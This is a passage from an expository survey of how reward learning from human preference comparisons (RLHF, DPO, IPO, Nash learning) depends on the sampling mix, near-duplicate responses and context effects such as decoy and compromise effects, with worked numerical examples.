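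The disagreement therefore comes down to whether one Bradley–Terry model really does fit. Heterogeneous preferences usually prevent it, even if each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally common types of user assign these rewards to three responses:

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
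| Type 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The second response has the highest average reward, 5 compared with 4.5 for the first. When the first two responses are equally common, DPO ranks the second above the first if the third makes up 2 percent of the samples, but below the first if the third makes up 4 percent. Such a small change reverses the ranking only because the first two responses are almost tied, each winning about half of their direct comparisons.

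Shirali and colleagues also used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They used a choice model, rather than direct comparisons, to estimate how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each of four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", and then computed Borda scores. When all four answers were equally common, the third ranked first, although each group's estimated values placed it second or third. Shifting a fifth of the probability between answers changed the winner. The result shows that real opinions can be divided in a way that produces a frequency effect, but because Shirali and colleagues selected the question, it doesn't show how common such divisions are.

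More direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found a cyclic component in these votes that exceeded sampling noise and that no single set of scores could reproduce. Heterogeneous preferences could cause this, but limited attention might too. Xing argues that a comparison can look like a toss-up either because two answers are almost equally good or because people fail to notice the difference. If some differences are easier to notice than others, Bradley–Terry scores can be misleading. The votes also compare whole models over many prompts, so they don't show how well one set of scores would fit the responses to a single prompt.

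A weaker condition is enough to protect the ranking. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies identity preference optimization (IPO), which tunes a model to beat randomly sampled candidates, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The resulting policy also follows Borda scores. Chen and colleagues proved that the mix can't change the order if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that whenever the majority ranks x above y and y above z, x beats z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. The replies to the grieving user don't meet this condition, because B beats C every time but A beats C only 55 percent of the time. The paper also shows that, without strong transitivity, for any number of responses above two and any place except last, there are consistent majority preferences and a mix that put the best response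 in that place.

They also proved that if one response beats every other by majority, some mix of sampled responses gives it the highest learned reward. In the example, any mix with less than 10 percent of C does this. But finding such a mix requires knowing something about the preferences in advance.

With IPO, the mix of responses matters even when a single Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and −3. Reward modelling recovers a difference of 1 between the top two under any mix. IPO uses the difference in their Borda scores, which is about 0.21 when the worst response makes up 10 percent of the samples and 0.05 when it makes up 90 percent. Both good responses nearly always beat the bad one, so comparisons with it do little to separate them. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, shifting samples towards better responses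 widens such differences and concentrates the tuned model's output on its most likely responses. If the developer then samples the next candidates from that model, each round can narrow the responses further until almost no variety remains.

### Reward models with few parameters

The Borda theorem assumes that every response can have its own score. A real reward model computes all scores from shared parameters, so common comparisons can determine the scores of rare responses.

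If everyone prefers y to y′, an unrestricted reward always ranks y higher, whatever the mix of responses. Anyone who prefers y′ to some third response also prefers y to it, so y has the higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues proved that learned rewards can reverse unanimous preferences, and these reversals therefore come from the shared weights. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended Ge and colleagues' proof to richer reward models.

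Suppose a reward model scores replies on only two features, how secular they are and how clear they are, and learns one weight for each. Between two equally secular replies, everyone prefers the clearer one. But 60 percent of people want replies to be more secular, 40 percent want them to be less secular, and both groups care about this much more than about clarity.

| Reply | Secular | Clear |
|---|---|---|
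| P | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 2 |
| S | 1 | 2 |

Everyone prefers S to Q. In every other pair, the more secular reply wins 60 percent of the time. Suppose P, Q and R are equally common and S makes up only 1 percent of the samples. The fit then depends mainly on matching the fact that Q beats P as often as R beats P, although Q is only slightly more secular than P and is less clear. The best fit gives clarity a negative weight, and S scores 0.06 below Q.

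When S makes up 10 percent of the samples, its unanimous wins over Q have more influence on the learned reward. The weight on clarity becomes positive, and S scores 0.22 above Q. The switch happens when S makes up just under 3 percent of the samples. More comparisons drawn from the same mix would not fix the error, which comes from the limited features and how often S appears.

Ge and colleagues' theorem shows that nothing in the training method prevents a reward model from reversing unanimous preferences, even with balanced comparisons, but it does not show that large neural reward models often do so.

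### How much satisfaction can training lose?

Borda scores identify the response that training favours, but they don't measure how much people lose when training favours the wrong one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss with distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve to the average satisfaction the trained policy achieves. The best possible value is 1, and a value of 2 means that training can lose half of the achievable satisfaction.

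In this model, each person's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1. A person prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function, u is the person's satisfaction, and η measures how reliably people choose the response that satisfies them more. If someone picks the worst possible response (satisfaction 0) over the best (satisfaction 1) 1 percent of the time, η is about 4.6.

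Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons only imperfectly show how strongly people feel. Suppose a few people get a satisfaction of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets a little from all the others and nothing from the special one. If the groups are the right sizes, every response wins exactly half of its comparisons. The special response has the highest average satisfaction, but with one comparison from each person, no method can tell it apart from the rest. Gölz and colleagues proved that this forces a distortion of at least (η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η), which is about 2.34 when η is 4.6.

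One analysis compares RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. It finds that DPO has the same distortion as RLHF. The bounds below are for large η.

| | Free to move away from the starting model | Limited in how far it can move |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about η, at most of order η² | Can grow exponentially in η; no upper limit for some correlated pairs |
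| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Unavoidable with one comparison per person | About η/2 | About η/2 |

The guarantee for Nash learning holds for any sampling method that gives every pair some chance of being drawn. The η² limit for RLHF holds for any candidate distribution, but only if the developer draws the two responses independently. When η is 4.6, the exact limit is about 5.5.

The exponential result comes from how often each response appears in the data. Suppose η = 4.6 and there are three responses, x, y and z, with z 100 times as common in the preference data as either of the others. For 95 percent of people, z gives a satisfaction of 1, x gives 0.22 and y gives 0. For the other 5 percent, y gives 1 and the others give 0. Both x and y usually lose to z, but y wins 5.9 percent of the time and x only 5.0 percent, because the 5 percent who prefer y almost always choose it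 over z. Since almost all comparisons involve z, y gets a higher reward than x.

This does no harm if the tuned model can write z. But if the starting model almost never writes z and the developer limits how far tuning can move the model, the choice is effectively between x and y, and RLHF favours y. About 70 percent of people prefer x to y, and average satisfaction is 0.21 with x but only 0.05 with y. This kind of gap can grow exponentially as η increases.

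Developers use candidates from models other than the one they are tuning, so mismatches are common, but a 100-to-1 mismatch on the crucial response is extreme. Gölz and colleagues leave open the worst-case performance of limited RLHF when the candidates come from the starting model. They know only that its distortion can reach about η. Their results give a reason to avoid large mismatches, but they don't yet show how much ordinary RLHF loses.

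### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another for each pair, instead of giving each response a single score. These probabilities are the payoffs of a game in which two players each choose a policy, a response is drawn from each policy, and the player whose response people prefer wins. Training looks for a policy that does at least as well as any opponent.

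With a fixed list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the solution is a maximal lottery. The margin of y over z is P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y). A maximal lottery is a probability distribution p over the responses such that a response drawn from p has a nonnegative expected margin over one drawn from any other distribution q. In the example of the grieving user, a majority prefers A to each of the other replies, so the lottery picks A whether C makes up 4 percent of the samples or a third of them. The share of C affects only how precisely the developer can estimate each preference.

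*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompt asked for a favourite colour. In the simulated population, two in five people ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the other three in five ranked blue first, then red, then green. Each dataset contained 2,048 simulated comparisons, in which the colours appeared equally often.

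When only red and blue were available, standard RLHF and a method that approximates maximal lotteries both learned to answer blue almost every time. Adding green did not change anyone's preference between red and blue, but RLHF then learned to answer red almost every time, while the other method still answered blue.

The Borda formula predicts this result. Red's score minus blue's is 0.5g − 0.1, where g is green's share of the samples, so red scores higher once green's share passes 20 percent. Green's share here was a third; at 10 percent, RLHF should still have favored blue. The experiment confirms that trained models can behave as the theory predicts in a setting with three one-word answers and known preferences. It does not measure how often human preference data produce such a switch.

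### What pairwise methods leave unsolved

The ideal solution in Nash learning doesn't depend on the candidate distribution, but the developer still has to estimate the pairwise probabilities. Gölz and colleagues' error bound for finite data grows as the rarest response becomes rarer. In practice, a neural network has to predict preferences for pairs that nobody has compared, and if it can't fit every pair, the common ones will dominate its fit too. Its predictions for responses that nobody sampled are extrapolations, so the omission effect remains.

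Pairwise methods also assume that the recorded choices reflect what people really prefer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* lists this among its limitations, since showing people pairs of sentences may not reveal their real preferences. It also notes that people may tend to choose whichever response comes first on the screen, which developers can offset by randomising the order.

A good average also doesn't protect minorities. The maximal lottery in the example gives A to everyone, including the 45 percent who rank it last. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee applies to the population as a whole, not to each group within it. Their method uses information about each user, such as account settings, to serve different policies to different people. It matches Gölz and colleagues'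 best possible bound for every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method requires each user's group memberships, both during and after training, and datasets without annotator information, such as HH, don't include them. If group membership doesn't help predict what people like, the method's guarantee is no better than the one Nash learning gives the whole population.

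Another approach keeps a single ranking but changes how votes count. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studied how far someone can raise a model's rank by strategically nominating models. It compared the standard Borda count with a harmonic version, which gives an option one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. For the three replies, the harmonic count gives A 0.70 points and B 0.725, so B still leads, but by less. The harmonic count also needs each voter's ranking of all the options, which preference data rarely contain.

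Maximal lotteries have a related weakness. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the probabilities the lottery assigns to the other responses, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding an approximate clone can change them, no matter how similar it is to the original.

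## What happens when several candidates say nearly the same thing?

An option's chances in an election shouldn't depend on whether someone has put a copy of it on the ballot. The economist Nicolaus Tideman formalized this idea as a requirement in 1987. He called a group of options clones if no voter ranks an outside option between two of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone, while at least one other remains, never changes whether a given outside option wins or whether the winner comes from the group, though it may change which clone wins.

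Plurality isn't independent of clones, so adding a near-copy of one response can change the outcome. In the earlier example of the grieving user, a second secular reply split the secular vote and left the spiritual reply with the most first choices.

Conitzer and colleagues point out that clones may be quite common among chatbot replies. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to concentrate its probability on a few kinds of answer, so repeated samples often give the same answer with different wording, order or length. The number of versions of each answer in the data therefore depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people want. A developer can merge identical texts, but approximate clones, which differ slightly but which people value almost equally, are harder to deal with.

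Near-copies can distort a learned reward. They divide the votes a single version would have received when annotators pick one response from several, and they change the mix of alternatives each response is compared with when annotators judge pairs. Both are frequency effects because annotators' preferences don't change, although a split vote can look like a context effect in pooled data.

### Splitting the vote

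Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem with a choice of favourite pet. Suppose the options are "dog" and "cat", and half of all people prefer each. If "feline" is added, the dog lovers should still pick "dog", while the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", giving shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter. A model that satisfies Luce's IIA can't produce these shares, because it must keep "dog" and "cat" equally likely. If "cat" and "feline" are also equally likely, each word gets a third.

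Standard training on choices among several responses uses a model of this kind, so split votes distort the scores. For the grief prompt, 30 percent of people chose each of the two secular replies and 40 percent chose the spiritual one. The model fits these shares exactly by scoring the spiritual reply ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, above each secular reply, even though 60 percent of people prefer either secular reply to the spiritual one. If annotators had compared only one secular reply with the spiritual one, the secular reply would have scored 0.41 above the spiritual reply.

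Suppose the starting model writes secular replies two-thirds of the time, and β, the strength of tuning, is 5. Training on the pairs raises the share of secular replies to 94 percent, while training on the triples lowers it to 32 percent.

Xu and colleagues worked out when such reversals happen. They assume that there are two kinds of response and two types of person. Each person wants one kind and is indifferent among all responses of that kind. The developer samples k candidates independently, and a share ζ of all samples are of the kind that the majority wants. With unlimited data, training gives the higher score to the other kind if the majority's share of the population is below:

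F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k)

The denominator is the probability that a candidate set contains both kinds of response. Only these mixed sets matter, because annotators can't show which kind they prefer when a set contains only one. F is the average share of the majority's kind within the mixed sets. If both kinds had the same score, the model would predict that annotators choose the majority's kind with probability F. When they choose it less often than that, training lowers its score.

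By symmetry, the formula gives the support that either kind of response needs in order to get the higher score:

| Candidates per set | Kind makes up 20% of samples | Kind makes up 50% of samples | Kind makes up 80% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% | 66% |
| 9 | 23% | 50% | 77% |

With pairs, the kind of response that a majority prefers gets the higher score. With larger sets, a common kind of response needs more than a majority to score higher, while a rare kind can do so with much less than a majority. The majority's preference is therefore harder to learn when the starting model already writes mostly what the majority wants.

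When 60 percent of people prefer a kind of response that makes up 80 percent of the samples, the majority is exactly at the threshold for sets of three and below it for sets of four. In simulations with these shares, Xu and colleagues found that models consistently wrote what the majority wanted when trained on pairs, but what the minority wanted when trained on larger sets. DPO failed in the same way as training with a separate reward model. The reversal was this complete partly because the penalty for drifting from the starting model weakened as the dataset grew. With a penalty of fixed strength, the tuned model would shift towards the kind of response the minority preferred but might still produce some of the other kind.

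### A test with a real reward model

Xu and colleagues also trained reward models on real text, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer, and GPT-4 a more informative one. One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from each model, and the other had 800 sets of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, choosing 30 percent of the time as someone who wanted a concise answer and 70 percent of the time as someone who wanted to learn more. It picked an answer from GPT-4 about 70 percent of the time, whether it was choosing from pairs or sets of four. The researchers then tested the reward models, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted about 70 percent of the choices correctly and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer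 higher. The model trained on sets of four predicted fewer than half correctly and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

This experiment was close to the threshold. Three of every four candidates came from GPT-4, so if all answers had equal scores, annotators would be expected to choose one from GPT-4 75 percent of the time. The simulated annotators did so 70 percent of the time. The theory predicts that the reward model would have ranked the answers correctly if 80 percent of the annotators had wanted an informative one. The experiment confirms that a neural network can make the predicted error, but the researchers chose the three-to-one mix themselves. They report similar results with other prompts, but all the annotators were simulated and the models date from 2023.

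The later colour experiment in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* doesn't test vote splitting, because it trained on pairs and its extra option wasn't a near-copy of another.

### Why converting choices into pairs does not help

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert each choice among several responses into pairs, which might give more robust results but could have other flaws. The obvious conversion pairs the chosen response with each rejected one. It doesn't help with the three replies to the grieving user:

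- The 30 people who chose the first secular reply each add a win for it over the spiritual reply.
- The 40 people who chose the spiritual reply each add a win for it over the first secular reply.
- The 30 people who chose the second secular reply add nothing to this comparison, although they too prefer the first secular reply to the spiritual one.

The spiritual reply therefore beats each secular reply by 40 to 30, and the Bradley–Terry model again scores it 0.29 higher. With the same conversion, the concise answer in the Oppenheimer experiment would beat each informative one by about 30 to 23.

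Researchers have converted four-way choices from Community Alignment into pairs in this way, but the risk is probably smaller there than with ordinary sampling because three of the four replies differ by design. Full rankings avoid the problem, because everyone who wants a secular reply ranks both secular replies above the spiritual one, which restores the 60-to-40 majority.

Another solution is to change the choice model. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trains language models directly on choices among several responses and on rankings of the top few, but one of its choice models is the multinomial logit, which assumes Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A developer who uses that model with this richer data still risks misreading preferences when similar responses split the vote.

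Economists have long used an alternative, the mixed logit, which lets preferences vary from person to person. *MixDPO* (2026) explains that the mixed logit was developed to overcome IIA and the assumption that everyone has the same preferences. In the grief example, it could represent 60 percent of people as strongly favouring both secular replies and 40 percent as strongly favouring the spiritual one. It would fit both the 60-to-40 split when either secular reply is paired with the spiritual one and the 30, 30 and 40 percent split when all three are offered. However, the developer has to specify how preferences vary, and richer specifications are harder to compute, interpret and estimate from the data.

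*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) uses a correlated probit model, in which the values that a random person assigns to different responses follow a joint normal distribution. Near-copies have highly correlated values, because someone who likes one usually likes the other. The paper proves that pairwise data can't reveal these correlations. Suppose two secular replies tie, and each beats a spiritual reply 60 percent of the time. If the secular replies are near-copies, then in a choice among all three, people should pick the spiritual reply 40 percent of the time and each secular reply 30 percent. If Luce's IIA holds, they should pick the spiritual reply 25 percent of the time and each secular reply 37.5 percent. The pairwise results are the same in both cases, so a developer needs three-way choices to tell them apart. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable conditions, such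 choices identify this kind of model almost completely.

### When pairs are not safe either

Some training methods go wrong even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning aims to make a language model's replies reflect the range of preferences in a population, and it scores each text by the logarithm of the probability that the model writes it. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one idea to another. Without the drift penalty, the model learns to write each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as often as each wording of the second. If both ideas have 10 wordings, the first idea appears 60 percent of the time, as intended. If the second has 100 wordings, the first appears only 13 percent of the time.

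Xu and colleagues proved that the first idea's share falls towards zero as the number of wordings of the second grows, and that another method, sequence likelihood calibration, has the same flaw. They expect both methods to favour long replies, because an idea that takes a thousand words has far more possible wordings than one that takes ten. This can happen even if the near-copies never appear in a candidate set.

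Ordinary Bradley–Terry training doesn't have this particular flaw, but near-copies can still reverse the order it learns from pairs when there are three kinds of response, though not when there are only two. The learned reward follows Borda scores, so each extra copy of a response gives more weight to comparisons with that response, which benefits the responses that do well against it.

In the earlier example with secular reply A, spiritual reply B and practical reply C, B ranked above A once C made up more than 10 percent of the samples. Suppose a pool contains ten versions of A, nine of B and one of C, each equally likely to be sampled. C makes up 5 percent, and A's versions rank first. Adding two rewordings of C raises its share to almost 14 percent, and B's versions then rank first.

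Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turned Tideman's idea into a requirement for reward training. They assume a measure of distance between responses, such as the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of each text. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two results:

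- The new response and the one it resembles get scores within δ of each other.
- The score of every response that was already in the set changes by at most δ.

This requirement on scores is stricter than Tideman's, which protects only the winner, but it applies only when the data match the true win rate for every pair. With less data, the developer learns something new from the comparisons that a near-copy adds, so the scores should be free to change.

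Standard Bradley–Terry training fails the requirement even when the new response is an exact copy. In the counterexample from Procaccia and colleagues, 40 percent of people rank the responses a, b, c, while 30 percent rank them c, a, b and 30 percent rank them b, c, a. Everyone occasionally makes random errors.

| Response | Win rate against a | Win rate against b | Win rate against c | Average without a copy | Average with a copy of c |
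|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The copied response, c, ranks last both before and after it is copied, but copying it moves b ahead of a, because b usually beats c and a usually loses to c. The majority preferences here form a Condorcet cycle. The example with the practical replies has no cycle, so near-copies can change the ranking without one.

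### Giving near-copies less weight

Merging responses solves the problem for exact copies, but merging near-copies requires a cutoff, and a response just beyond it would still count in full. Procaccia and colleagues instead give each response a weight that depends on how empty the space around it is. The weight is the probability that a point drawn at random from the space of all possible responses is closer to that response than to any other in the data. In training, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

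The learned scores now follow weighted win rates, in which comparisons with responses from a crowded region count for less. If c and its copy share the weight that c had alone, the averages for a and b return to 0.53 and 0.50, and a leads again. Procaccia and colleagues proved their method is robust to approximate clones, provided each person's rewards change only gradually with distance.

They also show that the weighted method approximates what standard training would learn if annotators compared responses drawn evenly from the entire space. The method therefore still depends on a mix of responses, but that mix is now an even spread over a space the developer defines, rather than whatever a language model happened to produce.

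To try the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write short descriptions of Paris and choose between them while playing three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

Two datasets each contained 1,000 comparisons. In the first, each description focused on romance, art or food, chosen at random. The second added a fourth topic, restaurants, that nearly duplicated food. Standard training gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With the weighted method, the average scores for the three topics were roughly the same on both.

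The Borda formula predicts the switch from romance to art under standard training. Suppose annotators always follow their stated interests and treat restaurants as food. With three equally common topics, romance wins 53 percent of comparisons on average and art wins 50 percent. Adding restaurants raises the share of food descriptions from a third to half. Art usually beats food and romance usually loses to it, so art rises to 55 percent and romance falls to 50 percent.

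This changed the mix far more than adding a single near-copy would. The population's majority preferences also formed a cycle, which makes the ranking easy to change. Procaccia and colleagues point out that a plain request to describe Paris might not produce such sharply separated topics, and that their study doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice or how often they cause harm.

### Who decides what counts as similar?

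The weighted method works only as well as its measure of similarity. Halpern and colleagues object that its guarantee depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the space of possible responses. The developer has to specify when two responses count as close instead of having to find duplicates.

Embeddings that mostly reflect wording are a serious problem for disputed values. Such an embedding could place "May your faith bring you strength" and "May your friends bring you strength" close together because they differ by one word, though they might be very different to a religious user. If the method treats them as near-copies, it splits between them a weight that each should have had in full. The embedding could also place two secular replies that differ mainly in length and layout far apart, so that they count as separate views. The robustness proof rules out the first error by assuming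 that people value nearby responses almost equally, but a developer would have to check that assumption with annotators.

The choice of space also matters. For the main results on Paris, Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in embedding space, which they acknowledge may include many points that aren't reasonable answers. When they used a narrower space around the observed descriptions, romance had the highest average score on both datasets. That is reassuring for this example, but the scheme can still give a response a large weight just for being far from the others, even if it is far from them because it is strange. The method also can't correct an omission effect. If nobody sampled a spiritual reply, the weight of that part of the space goes to the nearest secular replies.

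Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) raise a more technical objection in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, showing that the weights jump when a near-copy becomes an exact copy and that close neighbours can get very different weights. Both problems appear in an example from Procaccia and colleagues, who place three responses at corners of a square with sides of length 1. The response at the top right gets a weight of 0.375. When they add a near-copy 0.1 to its left, the copy gets 0.395 and the original only 0.025, because almost every point near the pair is closer to the copy. Moving the copy closer reduces the original's weight towards zero, but if the two coincide exactly, each gets half of 0.375.

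The imbalance doesn't contradict the robustness theorem, which assumes accurate win rates for every pair. Under that assumption, two near-copies have almost the same win rates, so it hardly matters which one gets the weight. But it could matter a great deal when there are few comparisons per response, because the result would depend mostly on the judgments about one of the copies.

No weighting scheme can have every property one might want. Berriaud and Wattenhofer consider one response far from a tight cluster of three, with the cluster getting half the total weight. If the three are equally far from one another, symmetry suggests giving each one-sixth of the total. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two look like copies, so they should share a quarter and the third should get the other quarter. As the cluster shrinks, the two arrangements become almost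 identical, yet their weights stay different.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop the requirement that a group of near-copies always has the same total weight as a single response. In their method, weights still change smoothly as responses move, close neighbours get similar weights, and a new near-copy barely affects the weights of distant responses. They designed the method mainly for benchmarks with overlapping tasks, and it too requires the user to supply the distance measure.

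The theory of Procaccia and colleagues requires many comparisons for every pair of responses, but a developer who samples new responses for each question may compare each response only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as a single option, which would give every option more comparisons. They leave open how different ways of clustering would affect the result.

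## Do people judge two responses differently when other responses are shown?

Near-copies and changes in the mix of samples can alter a learned reward even when no annotator's preferences change. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied whether an extra option can also change which of two others a person prefers. Most of their experiments used products or job candidates, but the experiments provide a test that also works for chatbot responses.

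The test is regularity, the rule that adding an option can't raise the probability that people choose one of the existing options. If every person has a fixed ranking, a new option can only take people away from the old ones, so regularity holds even when people disagree with each other. Such a population can still break Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as happened in the vote between two secular replies and a spiritual one. If an old option's share rises by more than chance would explain, some people must have changed their choice between the old options.

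### Similarity, attraction and compromise

In the similarity effect, a new option takes a disproportionate share from the options it resembles. Amos Tversky explained this in 1972 with a model called elimination by aspects. A person picks a feature at random, favouring important ones, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats until one is left. Suppose someone choosing a reply to console a friend picks the feature "secular" 60 percent of the time and "spiritual" 40 percent. Given one reply of each kind, they choose the secular one 60 percent of the time. Given two near-identical secular replies and a spiritual one, they narrow the set to the secular pair 60 percent of the time and then choose between the two at random, so the shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent. This breaks Luce's IIA, but neither original reply's share has risen. Huber, Payne and Puto point out in *Adding Asymmetrically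 Dominated Alternatives* (1982) that Tversky's model still requires regularity.

Huber, Payne and Puto set out to break that rule too. They asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, films for cameras and televisions, each described by two attributes. One problem had these options:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
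| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The decoy is plainly worse than the target, which costs the same and tastes better, but not plainly worse than the competitor, which costs more. As expected, students rarely chose the decoy, only about 2 percent of the time. Yet adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 percent. This attraction effect violates both Luce's IIA and regularity.

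The effect depended on the decoy's position. Decoys that were worse than the target on its weaker attribute, like the one in the table, added 13 points to the target's share, and making them even worse didn't add more. A decoy with the target's quality but a higher price added only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect was also small when 93 students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 53 percent, compared with 56 percent when the decoys were present. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier choices.

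The compromise effect doesn't require an inferior option. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that an option would gain when it became the middle one, and tested this on 372 students. Two of the televisions in his study cost $350 and $299, with picture quality of 85 and 80, and the third option varied:

| Third television | Share choosing the $350 television | Share choosing the $299 television |
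|---|---|---|
| $503, quality 100 | 51% | 23% |
| $146, quality 65 | 43% | 48% |

Whichever of the $299 and $350 televisions was the middle option got the larger share. Fixed rankings could produce these shares only if nearly everyone who chose the $503 television ranked the $299 one above the $350 one, which would be odd for people who had just chosen to pay extra for the best picture.

Simonson's battery experiment rules out this explanation. Students could choose a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2 percent risk of corrosion or one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 percent risk. The page also described a third battery that was unavailable. When the third battery lasted 10 hours with no risk, 66 percent chose the 12-hour battery. When it lasted 16 hours with a 6 percent risk, only 40 percent did. Changing only the unavailable battery therefore shifted the majority from the 12-hour battery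 to the 14-hour one. Across all the products he tested, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was the compromise, or middle option, and 9 of 11 differences were statistically significant.

| Effect | The extra option | What gains | Breaks Luce's IIA? | Breaks regularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Resembles one option and is about as good | The dissimilar option, relative to the similar one | Yes | No |
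| Attraction | Is plainly worse than one option but not the other | The option that is plainly better | Yes | Yes |
| Compromise | Is extreme, which leaves another option in the middle | The middle option | Yes | Only if the middle option gains more than it loses to the newcomer |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, express all three effects in one formula. The model starts with a base value for each option, then adds an adjustment for each other option in the set, for each pair of other options, and so on. The chance of choosing an option is e raised to its total value, divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole set. In the attraction effect, the decoy gives the target a positive adjustment. In the similarity effect, similar options give each other negative adjustments. In the compromise effect, a pair of extreme options gives the option between them a positive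 adjustment.

The formula can reproduce any pattern of choices, so a good fit doesn't reveal the cause. In the example of the grieving user, a base value of 0.41 for each secular reply and 0 for the spiritual reply yields the 60-to-40 split in pairs. To match the shares of 30, 30 and 40 percent when all three replies are shown, each secular reply must lower the other's value by 0.69. But those shares could also come from 100 people with fixed rankings, none of whom thinks less of a secular reply because another one is present.

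### Why would an extra option change a choice?

Huber and colleagues suggested several mechanisms. A very poor decoy widens the range of quality shown, which may make the 20-point gap between the two main beers seem smaller. People may also compare options in pairs and count wins, which helps the target because it easily beats the decoy. Or they may assume that every listed option is popular, and lean towards the part of the range where two options are close together. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, tested the popularity explanation with beers, cars and television sets and found support for it. They also identified six other variables that help explain the size of the effect, including how similar the decoy is to the target, how much people know about the product and how involved they are in the task.

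Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify. Reasons such as "it beats that one on quality at the same price" and "it's a reasonable middle course" don't depend on taste. To test this explanation, he told some students that their choices were confidential and others that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification. The attraction effect was 17 points larger on average in the second group. The compromise effect was hardly any larger, which is evidence against the idea that it is caused by the need to justify a choice to others.

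If Simonson is right about the attraction effect, it should be stronger among annotators who know a supervisor will check their work or who must write a reason for each choice. Both requirements are common ways to improve annotation quality. The other responses shown should matter most when annotators have no firm view. A devout person is unlikely to switch from the spiritual reply to the secular one because a clumsier secular reply was added, but someone who finds both original replies acceptable might.

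### How robust is the attraction effect?

Two 2014 papers, one by Frederick, Lee and Baskin and the other by Yang and Lynn, reported failures to replicate the attraction effect. Huber and colleagues published a reply that year. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) cite all three papers in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* and conclude that the effect replicates consistently when researchers keep the main features of the original design.

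The critics object to that design. In a typical experiment, a toaster oven is rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. Numbers like these make it obvious when one option beats another on every attribute. The effect typically disappears when people taste a drink, or when they judge hotel rooms from photographs instead of quality scores. The reply doesn't really answer this objection, because an effect can be reproducible under the original conditions and still be rare outside them.

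Other evidence suggests that the effect is not limited to options presented in numerical tables. Valkanova and Yordanov cite a 1999 hiring study in which it occurred even when people judged candidates from videos, without numerical data. They also cite studies that found it in frogs and amoeboid organisms. Simonson reports that it appeared when people chose between gambles and then played one of them for real money, so it can occur even when people have a financial incentive to choose well. He also describes an experiment in which explaining the attribute values more fully weakened the effect but did not remove it.

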